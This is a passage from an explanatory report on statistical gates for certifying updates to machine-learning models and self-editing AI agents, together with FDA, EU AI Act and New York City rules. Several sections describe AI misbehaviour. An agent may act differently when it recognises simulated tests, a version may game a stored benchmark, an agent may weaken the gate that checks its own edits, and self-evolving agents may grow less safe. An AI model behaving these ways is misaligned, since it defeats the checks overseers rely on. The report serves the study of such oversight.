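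The share of free certificates depends heavily on the choice of updates. Most pairs were simple classifiers built on fixed features, and for many types of harmless update the two versions almost never disagreed. The 70 pairs of fine-tuned language models disagreed on up to 31% of cases. A low disagreement rate proves that an update is safe, but updates with a high rate can be safe too.

The main guarantee does not cover losses based on an AI judge or human preferences, or losses that depend on more than the final decision, such as errors in a model's stated confidence. An extension covers losses that change smoothly with the model's score, but not open-ended text. Staff must also choose which cases to label before they know the outcomes. Reviewing files because applicants complained, for example, biases the estimate.

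A lender that wants to compare default rates between the current model and the candidate also has a selective labels problem. It has no repayment data on people whom only the candidate would approve, so labels are missing for some of the cases where the two models disagree, which are the only cases that matter to the comparison.

### Promoting control policies for a lifetime

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) applies an error budget to control policies, the rules that choose the actions of a robot or other machine. Developers often train these policies in a simulator, which may be inaccurate. Dejavu, the paper's method, uses importance weighting to test each new policy on records from the policy now in use. It replaces the current policy only if an upper bound on the new policy's average total cost is below a fixed limit. An inaccurate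 simulator causes more new policies to be rejected but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

The successive shares of δ are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. When a policy passes, Dejavu carries that test's share over to the next test. This is valid because a false promotion would mean the series had already failed, while a correct promotion uses none of the allowed error. During a long run of promotions, the share available to each test approaches about 65% of δ instead of zero.

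After a refusal, Dejavu reuses the same records for the next candidate, so the developer may not use those records or the test results to train or choose it. The tree method of Feng and colleagues lets developers learn from each pass or fail result, but it has to divide δ among many more possibilities.

Tangri and Calliess compared four methods on three simulated tasks, with 20 runs each. Dejavu stayed within its limit on failures and earned more reward than the other two safe methods. One of those, an older method with a similar test, hardly changed its starting policy. A method that learned directly in the target environment earned the most reward but often exceeded the cost limit. With 20 runs per task, even zero failures would leave a 95% upper bound of 14% on the failure probability, so the experiment can't confirm the promised limit of 10%.

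Because the cost limit never moves, small permitted losses in safety can't add up over successive updates. But the test doesn't check reward, so a promoted policy can be safe but worse at its task. The guarantee requires a safe starting policy, costs with a known maximum, and a known limit on the weights used to adjust the records. It covers average cost, so a policy that passes the test can still cause a rare disaster.

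### When the population drifts between updates

Most of these guarantees assume that the population stays the same, at least while the lender collects the data for each check. Zhang and colleagues make no guarantee about later shifts. Tangri and Calliess assume that the machine's environment never changes and that the recorded runs are independent of each other.

Feng and colleagues found that gradual change does BAC little harm if it affects all versions alike, so that their ranking stays the same. They then simulated candidates that were worse than the current version on average but better at certain times. BAC approved some of them during their good periods. At the end of the run its model scored 63% on both measures, while the original would have scored 77%. The final round exaggerates the damage, since the averages over the whole run were 69% and 71%. Feng and colleagues recommend checking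 that the ranking of versions is reasonably stable before using either policy.

Balachandran tested DISCERN under drift. The 95% confidence sequence for the change in risk missed a moving average of the true value in 6.4% of runs with smooth drift and 15.9% of runs with sudden bursts. When the sequence was restarted every 2,000 cases, the miss rates were 0.01% and 6.5%, but these are rates per window, and each run had 20 windows. The chance of at least one miss in a run could therefore be much higher than 6.5%.

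Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, builds drift into the approval policy. The method runs many approval strategies side by side, from cautious to eager, and gives each a weight that shrinks exponentially as its losses accumulate. The system can also decline to make a prediction, at a fixed cost. For the lender, this would mean sending the application to staff. The expected average loss, including the cost of declining, is then at most

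cost of declining + ε

If a referral counts as a loss of 0.04 and ε is 0.01, the average loss stays at or below 0.05, however bad the proposed updates are. The system declines more often when the population is unstable and approves updates faster when the population is stable.

The proof allows the population to react to the deployed model, but the lender must know a limit on how much any model's risk can rise from one round to the next. The proof also requires a new random sample of labelled cases every round, which rules out labels such as loan repayment that are observed only for approved applicants. The loss must be convex in the prediction, as squared error is, so a count of wrong decisions doesn't qualify. The guarantee covers only the average over the whole period, so individual months can still be bad.

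## What happens when an AI agent proposes its own updates?

A language-model agent can edit the software around its model, such as its prompts, tools, memory and code. For example, the lender's agent might rewrite its instructions for reading payslips after every mistake. The check that accepts or rejects such an edit, often called a *gate*, has the same problems as a check on updates written by engineers, but on a larger scale.

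An agent could easily make a hundred proposals in a night, but people still have to label the test cases. Suppose the lender gives each successive proposal a smaller share of a 5% failure probability (δ) and tests each one on new files. Certifying 100 proposals at a tolerance (α) of 5% would take about 21,000 reviewed files, even if no file contained a violation. The agent can also learn from every verdict, so a reused test set quickly becomes unreliable.

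Many self-editing agents follow a much simpler rule and keep any edit that raises their score on a fixed test set. Suppose a useless edit changes the result on 10 of 40 test cases, and each change is equally likely to be a fix or a new error. The score then rises 38% of the time. In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) tested this rule on small language models that edited their own prompts. When no real improvement was available, the agents kept 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of these didn't help on a larger set of new questions. The most fragile agent lost 4.9 points of accuracy.

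### Continual validation, step by step

In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) simulate labelled cases because real ones are scarce. Their method, continual validation, is for agents that analyse data and reach yes-or-no conclusions, such as whether a generic drug is equivalent to the original. The risk is the false-positive rate, or how often the agent concludes yes when the correct answer is no. A single change can greatly affect this rate, which rose from 8.2% to 78% in one agent they cite when Claude Haiku 3.5 replaced Claude Sonnet 3.5.

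Each proposed update goes through six steps:

1. Freeze the new version, including its model, prompts, tools, code and thresholds.
2. List the scenarios to test. One might be a study with 36 volunteers, a 10% dropout rate and a drug exactly at the edge of the acceptable range. If the new version uses information that no existing scenario varies, add scenarios that vary it.
3. Simulate a fixed number of new datasets in each scenario. The right answer is always no, so every yes is a false positive.
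4. Run the new version and a standard reference analysis on the same datasets.
5. Compute an upper confidence bound on the new version's false-positive rate in each scenario.
6. Deploy the new version only if the bound is at most α′, a level slightly below α, in every scenario. Otherwise, keep the current version. Either way, the proposer learns the result.

The reference analysis makes the bound in step 5 tighter. Its false-positive rate has a known upper limit, b, so the new version's rate is at most

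b + rate of added false positives − rate of removed false positives

Suppose b is 3%, and the reference produces 300 false positives in 10,000 datasets. The new version produces the same 300 and 100 more. A direct bound based on all 400 is about 4.6%. A bound on the 100 new ones alone is about 1.4%, and adding b brings the total to 4.4%. The method uses the smaller figure, so the new version passes at α′ = 4.5%.

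Update number r gets a share of δ proportional to 1/r². As with slices of users, the method doesn't need to divide this share among the scenarios. With probability at least 1 − δ, no version that ever goes live has a false-positive rate above α′ in any scenario tested for it. The formula for α′ is

α′ = (α − δ) / (1 − δ)

With α = 5% and δ = 0.5%, this gives 4.52%. The reduction keeps the chance of a false positive in each future decision at or below 5%, even allowing for the 0.5% chance that a bad version gets through.

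The proposer can see every verdict without weakening the guarantee, because each update is tested on datasets created after the proposer wrote it. A stored benchmark lacks this protection. In an extreme case, a version could match the reference's output on every stored dataset and output yes on all others. It would pass the benchmark but have a false-positive rate of 100% on new datasets.

Running a language model on thousands of datasets is expensive. If the agent can only choose among a fixed set of analyses, the developer can instead test a rule that returns a positive result whenever any of those analyses would. The agent can't have more false positives than this rule, whichever analysis it picks, so the certificate remains valid if the model or prompt changes.

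### Results in drug studies and product tests

Sun and colleagues tested the method on two agents. One decided whether a drug delivers its active substance to the body in the same way as a reference product. The other decided whether a shopping app should launch a new feature after a 14-day trial. In both cases, Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as the developer and proposed one update in each of ten rounds. The researchers ran each method 20 times, with a tolerance of 5%.

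| Method | Drug studies: runs that ever exceeded 5% | Product tests: runs that ever exceeded 5% |
|---|---|---|
| No validation | 100% | 60% |
| Deploy if power improves | 100% | 95% |
| Fixed benchmark | 20% | 0% |
| Learn then Test | 0% | 0% |
| Continual validation | 0% | 0% |

Without validation, false-positive rates reached 9.8% in the drug studies and 18.3% in the product tests. With continual validation, they were at most 4.5% and 4.4%.

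*Power* is the chance of detecting a real effect. Sun and colleagues compared each method's power with that of an ideal method with accurate estimates of every version's error rate and power. Continual validation kept 82% of the attainable power in the drug studies and 96% in the product tests. Learn then Test kept 52% and 80%, because it can only choose among settings listed in advance, so it can't use new rules the developer invents. Even 96% of the attainable power can be low, since the final version in the product tests detected only 21% of real improvements.

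The feedback was sometimes useful. In one product run, the developer proposed checking the results every day, which would have raised the false-positive rate to 17%. After the method rejected this, the developer wrote a rule that allowed an early launch only on very strong evidence and adjusted the threshold for day 14.

Twenty clean runs are too few to confirm a lifetime failure probability of 0.5%, so the case for that figure depends on the proof.

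### The guarantee covers only simulated scenarios

The proof doesn't cover situations that nobody simulated. Sun and colleagues checked the drug agent in 690 further scenarios. Its false-positive rate stayed within 5% in at least 666 of them and peaked at 5.8%. All the failures occurred when a volunteer's chance of dropping out depended on how they responded to the drug.

An update may also behave well only in the tested scenarios. The main experiment used studies with 24, 36 and 48 volunteers. When Sun and colleagues drew scenarios at random instead, the method rejected 12 updates that raised the false-positive rate at other study sizes. Some of these updates changed nothing at the original sizes, so testing on the original scenarios couldn't have revealed the problem. With random scenarios, the method still kept 79% of the attainable power.

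The proof also assumes that real data resemble the simulated data and that the agent can't tell a simulated study from a real one. An agent that recognised the simulations and behaved differently in them would invalidate the guarantee. The agent must also keep its memory frozen between studies and analyse each study only once, because repeating the analysis until the answer is yes would be a different procedure from the one the proof covers.

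The same framework works for any risk that has a valid upper bound, so the lender could try it on wrongful refusals. The lender could generate applications that meet its criteria, so any refusal would be wrongful, and create separate scenarios for groups A and B. But the certificate would apply only to the generated applications, and real ones may contain problems nobody thought to include.

### Gates that certify improvement

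Most of the other gates published in 2026 test whether a new version is better than the current one. They typically run both versions on the same cases and check where the results differ.

ZayxShawn's gate, PACE, uses testing by betting. The evidence for an edit starts at 1, grows by 50% after each case that only the new version gets right, and halves after each case that only the old version gets right. The edit passes when the evidence reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins for the new version. ZayxShawn tested PACE by hiding one real improvement among many noisy proposals. Under the simple rule, 30% to 42% of accepted edits brought no benefit, while PACE accepted only the real improvement. The 5% limit on false approvals applies to each candidate separately, so they can still accumulate over a run. The proof also doesn't cover an agent that adapts its proposals to a reused test set.

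An edit can raise the average score while breaking tasks the agent could already do. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) counts the tasks an edit fixes and the tasks it breaks. It accepts the edit only if chance is unlikely to explain the difference and the share of broken tasks is below a cap. Five fixes and three breakages aren't enough, because a useless edit that changes eight results would do at least that well 36% of the time. It would produce eight fixes and no breakages only 0.4% of the time. Users can also make each breakage count for more than a fix.

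Across five benchmarks and four language models, SAGE's accepted edits broke a smaller share of previously solved tasks than the simple rule's did in 19 of 20 combinations, and the same share in the other. With DeepSeek-V4 on the OfficeQA benchmark, the share fell from 42.8% to zero. Final scores were 8.7 points higher on average, which is probably better evidence of SAGE's value because the gate directly limits breakages on its validation cases. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers one comparison at a time, not a whole run on the same validation cases.

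Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, do cover the whole run. Their method, REUSE, tells the proposer only which candidate passed, if any. This makes it possible to count every series of verdicts that the proposer could have seen, as in the tree method for hospital software. With K candidates per round, the number of possible histories before round t with p approvals is

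C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ

REUSE divides δ among all these histories and the candidates that could follow them. With eight candidates per round and δ = 5%, a comparison in round 100 after three approvals gets a share of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. If half of that goes to the test for improvement, a candidate can still pass by winning on 53 cases and losing on none.

In one experiment, a small language model proposed changes to a classifier for 200 rounds, each using the same 2,000 test cases. Over 30 runs, a simple rule that picked the best-scoring candidate led to 75 false approvals out of about 390. A test similar to PACE made 4 out of about 190, and REUSE made none out of about 96. But accuracy rose by about 7 points under both REUSE and the simple rule, so the false approvals did little lasting damage in this task.

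*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) uses a weaker guarantee so that more good updates can pass. Its method, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted updates that lose ε or more. Each accepted update increases the allowance for later tests, and a language model sets how much of it each candidate gets. Poor allocation can waste the allowance but can't break the guarantee.

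On question-answering and coding tasks, 45.59% of the updates that the simple rule accepted brought no improvement, compared with 2.78% for TRUST. PACE had an even lower rate in the same tests, about 1.1%, but its agents improved less, gaining 22.4 points on average compared with 24.8 for TRUST. Two stricter gates, designed to limit the chance of even one false approval, accepted almost no updates.

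TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than its results. With the settings used, it allows up to 30% of accepted updates to lose 10 points or more. The proof also relies on a limit on how much reusing the 200 validation cases inflates a candidate's results. Gao and colleagues assumed that an update with a true loss of 10 points would still show an average loss of at least 8 on reused cases, but they don't provide a way to estimate this limit from data.

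### A better version can still be unsafe

A gate that certifies improvement can approve an edit that breaks a safety limit. In the product tests, deploying any version with better power led to false-positive rates as high as 81.7%. An agent that recommends almost every launch has high power because it also recommends almost every good feature. Continual validation can approve a version that is within the limit but worse than the current one, though a developer can add a test for improvement without affecting the limit.

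In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) requires each update to improve at least one main objective by a set amount and be no more than ε worse than a fixed reference on every protected capability. The update must also obey fixed rules, such as which tools the agent may use. Each update gets new test cases, and a trusted evaluation procedure checks a separate sample in case the update has made an AI judge too generous. If the developer replaces the reference, the new one has to pass a test against the old one, so the total permitted loss stays explicit.

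In Lonkar's simulation, harmful updates lowered true performance by 10 points, but the judge added 25 points to every update's score. The gate accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated series of ten candidates without the correction for the judge, and in none with it. The correction needs a lot of data, since the gate accepted only 66% of good updates with 5,000 cases per sample but all of them with 20,000. Lonkar stresses that the experiment was synthetic and the method still needs testing on a real agent.

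*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) considers edits that change the data the agent later encounters. The proposed gate computes a lower bound on an edit's benefit, then subtracts an allowance for this feedback. The allowance requires a limit on how strongly edits can affect the data, as in performative risk control. Sengupta describes the safety of the whole combination as an open question. The gate was too slow to include in the live tests on 52 software tasks, so the four or five extra tasks the agents solved are not evidence for it. Each result also came from a single run.

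| Method | What it is meant to limit | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| PACE | Chance that a particular useless edit passes | Maths and science questions |
| SAGE | Chance that a particular useless edit passes | Five text benchmarks |
| REUSE | Chance that any useless edit passes during a run | One classification task |
| TRUST | Expected share of accepted edits that lose ε or more | Question answering and coding |
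| Continual validation | Chance of ever deploying a version above α′ in a tested scenario | Simulated drug studies and product tests |
| Lonkar's method | Chance of ever accepting an edit that doesn't improve enough or harms a protected capability | Synthetic simulation |
| Sengupta's gate | Chance of ever accepting a harmful edit (unproved with feedback) | Not used in the live tests |

### Limits of learning from finite evidence

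These gates judge one version at a time. To guarantee that an agent will keep learning reliably as it edits itself, there must be a limit on what it can become. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) considers all the prediction rules an agent could reach through its own edits. It measures their collective capacity by *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases for which the rules can reproduce every possible pattern of yes-or-no labels. The paper proves that learning from a finite sample is guaranteed for every possible population if and only if this capacity is bounded.

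Suppose an agent fits a curve to its data and adds a term whenever doing so improves the fit. With 1,000 terms, the curve can match any labels on 1,000 different points, even random labels, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will predict new cases accurately.

The proposed remedy is to allow an edit only if it reduces the validation error by a set margin and keeps the new version within a family whose capacity the developer limited in advance. If the margin ensures that each edit lowers the true risk by at least 1 percentage point, an agent that starts with a risk of 8% can make at most eight edits.

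The theorem is about the worst possible population, so it doesn't show that any particular agent will fail. It is also consistent with continual validation and REUSE, which don't need to limit the agent's complexity because they certify individual versions and restrict how test data can influence proposals.

The remedy fails if the agent can edit the gate, because an agent rewarded for further edits may have reason to weaken it. A second gate could protect the first, but it would need protection too. Wang, Dorchen and Jin describe this regress but don't claim to solve it.

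In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) construct an agent whose first update succeeds but whose chance of producing another qualifying update then vanishes. A certificate for one update therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent can produce another good one.

They also show how a gate can block all further progress. Their first rule approves an update only if its gains on failed tasks outweigh the largest loss the rule allows on tasks the agent already does well. Suppose an agent succeeds at 96% of its tasks, and the rule lets average performance on those tasks change by up to 5 points. The possible loss is 0.96 × 5 = 4.8 points overall, but fixing every failure would add only 4, so no update can pass. A second rule uses each candidate's measured losses instead and can approve some of these updates. As the agent approaches a perfect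 score, however, the gains get smaller and take more tests to verify.

Cai and colleagues retested 288 edits proposed in an experiment with coding tasks, and about a third appeared to meet the target. Only two had passed the original validation, which used 48 tasks at a time. The shortage of validation data probably blocked many useful edits.

### Few tests of harm and none of fairness gaps

The experiments with PACE, SAGE, REUSE and TRUST measured accuracy or other task scores. Sun and colleagues leave safety measures for REUSE to future work. Continual validation does limit one potentially harmful mistake, a false positive that could lead to the approval of a drug that isn't equivalent. But none of these experiments set a limit on harmful outputs or on a gap between demographic groups. Cai and colleagues extend their theory to protect separate groups of tasks, but the extension lacks guarantees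 for finite data.

Other researchers have measured harm without using these gates and often find that it increases. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that one agent's rate of unsafe completions on computer tasks rose from 39.5% to 55.3%, and that experience with harmless tasks alone can make later attacks more successful. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) isolates the effect of memory by keeping the language model fixed and comparing the success of attacks before and after the agent gains experience.

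The evidence is mixed. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), changes to memory and tools made agents less safe, and reminders in the prompt weren't enough to prevent this. But in one interactive setting, self-modification did not reduce safety.

A gate that checks only task scores can't detect such changes. The lender could add a test for harmful outputs, but people would have to label outputs from every new version. If the lender tolerates violations in 1% of outputs and divides a 5% failure probability among the updates in the same shrinking shares, the hundredth update would need about 1,260 outputs in a row without a violation to pass.

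*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that controls that block a harmful action usually don't repair the memory or workflow that led to it. According to the *Cross-Scenario Survey*, it is still an open question whether an agent can stay safe through repeated self-edits without any human input.

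## What do regulators require of systems that keep changing?

Regulators ask for some of what a valid guarantee needs, such as separate test data, limits chosen in advance and monitoring after release. They rarely specify how large the tolerance may be, how certain the company must be, or how to maintain that certainty through repeated updates. The company usually chooses the tolerance and the level of certainty itself.

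### The FDA's plans for future updates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that diagnoses or treats disease as a medical device. A manufacturer that wants to make a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally has to submit a new application. Under a 2022 law, it can instead include a *predetermined change control plan* in an earlier application. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed updates without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts:

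1. A description of each planned change, including how often it will happen, whether software or people will carry it out, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
2. A protocol for making and testing each change, which covers the data, the retraining, the criteria for passing, and how the manufacturer will install the update and inform users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, separately and in combination.

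The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025, and *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same three parts in the new version.

One of the FDA's examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms while keeping its sensitivity within a non-inferiority margin of the original device's. If the new version passes the planned test, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. But if the new version can also predict instability before it starts, the manufacturer needs a new application to claim this, because the plan didn't include it.

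An update has to follow the methods in the plan as well as be a type of change the plan allows. In another example, a manufacturer retrains ventilator software as planned but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so that update needs a new application too. The guidance isn't binding, but manufacturers must follow an authorised plan. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can seize the product or seek an injunction.

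### What the FDA asks about testing

Developers should not have access to the test data, which should generally come from different sites than the training data did. The test data should also represent the intended patients in characteristics such as race, sex, age and disease severity. The FDA asks whether combinations of these groups are adequately represented, and how the manufacturer will notice if performance declines for one group after release. It sets no minimum number of patients per group.

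If a manufacturer plans to test several updates on the same data, the FDA also asks how it will keep its developers from learning too much about that data. The manufacturer could tell developers only whether each update passed, as in the procedures of Feng and colleagues, but the guidance doesn't require any particular correction for the reuse.

If an update fails its test, the manufacturer must not release it. The manufacturer may retest it if an investigation shows that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. This is reasonable if a scanner was broken, but a retest also gives a bad update another chance to pass, and manufacturers have more reason to look for broken scanners after a failure than after a pass.

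The manufacturer also proposes the margin, the statistical test and the sample size. Suppose the original alarm software detects 90% of unstable episodes, the margin is 5 percentage points, and the new version also detects 90% in testing. A test on 100 episodes is too small to show with 95% confidence, using the exact binomial bound, that the new version's true detection rate is at least 85%. With 200 episodes, the new version passes at 95% confidence but fails at 99%. FDA staff can object to a weak choice when they review the plan, but the guidance gives no standard confidence level.

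The guidance addresses bio-creep, the slow decline that can result when each version only has to match the last one. Manufacturers should compare each update with both the original device and the latest version. This limits how far performance can fall below the original, but it doesn't protect later improvements. Suppose sensitivity starts at 79%, rises to 90%, and then falls to 86%, 82% and 78%. With a margin of 5 points, every step passes both comparisons. Comparing each update with all approved versions would block the 82% version, because it is 8 points below the best one, and sensitivity would stay at 86%. One of the FDA's suggested questions mentions "previously validated versions, including the original version", which could support this stricter test.

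A separate rule limits decline from one product to the next. The FDA clears many devices because they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A manufacturer must compare its new device with the version of the older one that the FDA reviewed, without any updates later made under a plan. An updated version can be used for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

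### Where the medical rules stand in late 2026

The FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lives, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include finalising it and drafting advice on generative AI. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate generative AI devices and monitor them after release.

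The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) also published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) that month. According to the insurer Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*, the document covers medical software in general, not just AI, and assumes that planned changes will not change the software's intended use. Australia's draft guidance also rules out plans that describe improvements only vaguely.

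### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act treats most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so it would cover the lender. Article 9 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. This is close to requiring α and δ, but the provider chooses their values.

Article 15 requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and to take measures against any such feedback loops. The lender could weaken the loop in which reviewers endorse its model's mistakes by having some reviewers decide without seeing the model's recommendation.

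The clause may not cover every kind of performativity. A model that doesn't continue to learn can lower borrowers' credit scores by approving loans they can't repay. The Act's general duty to manage risks might still apply to such a model.

Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. For a system that continues to learn, changes don't count as substantial modifications if the provider planned them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documents. This arrangement resembles an FDA plan, except that for credit scoring the provider does the assessment itself. A plan to "retrain every quarter and deploy if performance is acceptable" might therefore go unchallenged until a regulator asked to see it.

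Article 72 requires the provider to follow a written monitoring plan, collecting and analysing performance data throughout the system's life to check that it still complies. It doesn't prescribe a statistical test, so a provider may use an anytime-valid monitor or repeat an ordinary test every month, even though the chance of at least one false alarm grows with each repetition.

These high-risk duties don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment, part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. Most systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives owners a reason to delay major improvements. Technical standards may eventually supply some of the missing detail. Providers that follow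 the EU's official standards will be presumed to comply with the requirements those standards cover.

### New York City's yearly bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, applies to automated tools that screen job candidates or employees seeking promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and a summary of the results is public. For tools that select candidates, the auditor calculates

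impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

The auditor does this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs through one tool.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 180 | 30% | 1.00 |
| B | 380 | 95 | 25% | 0.83 |
| C | 20 | 4 | 20% | 0.67 |

Group C's impact ratio of 0.67 would fail the four-fifths test used in US employment law, but the city sets no passing ratio. The employer meets the audit requirement by publishing the ratio, although it could still face a discrimination claim. The auditor also doesn't have to report any uncertainty. A 95% interval for group C's selection rate runs from about 6% to 44%, so even if group A's rate is exactly 30%, C's true impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.5.

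Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, however large the group is. Among 100,000 applicants, an auditor could omit a group of 1,900 people, which is enough to estimate a selection rate to within about 2 percentage points. Among 1,000 applicants, the auditor has to include a group of 20.

For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5% could have an impact ratio of 1 for every group even if nearly all its interviewees come from one group.

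The law requires a yearly audit but doesn't expressly require a new one after each update, so the published ratio may describe a version of the tool that the employer no longer uses.

It is unclear how many employers comply with the law. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that play a large part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with a bad ratio has more reason to decide that its tool is exempt, so the published ratios may be better than is typical.

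A 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

### A more detailed procedure from Fraunhofer

Assessment catalogues give companies and auditors a more detailed procedure to follow. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) is one such catalogue, from Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation. It divides fairness into two risk areas, fairness itself and "control of dynamics", which concerns whether the system stays fair as conditions change. Both areas follow the same steps: analyse the risks and set objectives, choose criteria for meeting them, document the measures taken, and make an overall assessment. The measures cover the data, the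 AI component, the system around it, and its operation.

The lender could apply these steps to its limit on wrongful refusals:

- The objective is to keep the rate at or below 5% in each group for as long as the system runs.
- The criterion is that the evidence in a betting test stays below 20 for each group.
- For the data, staff review a random sample of new files from each group every week.
- For the AI component, the lender changes the model only through approved updates.
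- For the surrounding system, staff take over a group's decisions after an alarm.
- For operation, a named person checks the monitor and records every alarm.

Writing this down would give an auditor something specific to check, such as whether staff really took over after the last alarm. But the catalogue can't set the same limits for every system. Poretschkin and colleagues argue that the right criteria depend heavily on how a company uses its system, and that screening job applications calls for different requirements from inspecting car bodies.

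### Which numbers should the rules fix?

| | FDA plans | EU AI Act | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | Manufacturer proposes it, FDA reviews it | Provider sets it in advance | None |
| Confidence level | Manufacturer proposes it, FDA reviews it | None set | None |
| Minimum group size | None | None | None, but groups below 2% of the data are optional |
| Repeated tests | Manufacturer explains how it will prevent bias | No rule | Yearly audit, no correction |

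Regulators have more reason to leave the tolerance open than any other number, because a missed heart attack and an unnecessary alarm cause different amounts of harm, and no single limit suits both. Minimum group sizes can also block useful products. Certifying an error rate of 5% takes at least 59 error-free cases, or 472 for eight separate groups, and a rare disease may not have that many patients. Detailed rules can lock in poor methods too. A rule based on the simple form of Hoeffding's inequality would require about ten times as many error-free cases here as the exact binomial bound.

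The argument for setting confidence levels and limits in regulation is that companies could otherwise choose whatever values make their products pass. Buyers would also struggle to compare products tested at different confidence levels, and inspectors would have no set limit to enforce.

Setting only one number can make matters worse. Suppose New York required an impact ratio of at least 0.8 but had no rule about uncertainty. If a fair tool gave everyone a 30% chance of selection, and the comparison group's actual rate was exactly 30%, a group of 20 people would fall below 0.8 about 24% of the time. With two such groups, the chance that at least one would fail is 42%. Employers could be punished for bad luck, or might avoid punishment by adjusting decisions about individuals.

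A regulator could let each field set its own tolerance and still fix the rules for testing. Companies would declare their tolerance and failure probability before testing, report an interval for every group, and use one error budget for all the updates in a plan. These rules would require more test data, but not a prohibitive amount. If a company divides a 5% failure probability equally among 20 updates, each update needs at least 117 test cases, all without errors, to certify an error rate of at most 5%. That is about twice as many as a single test would need.
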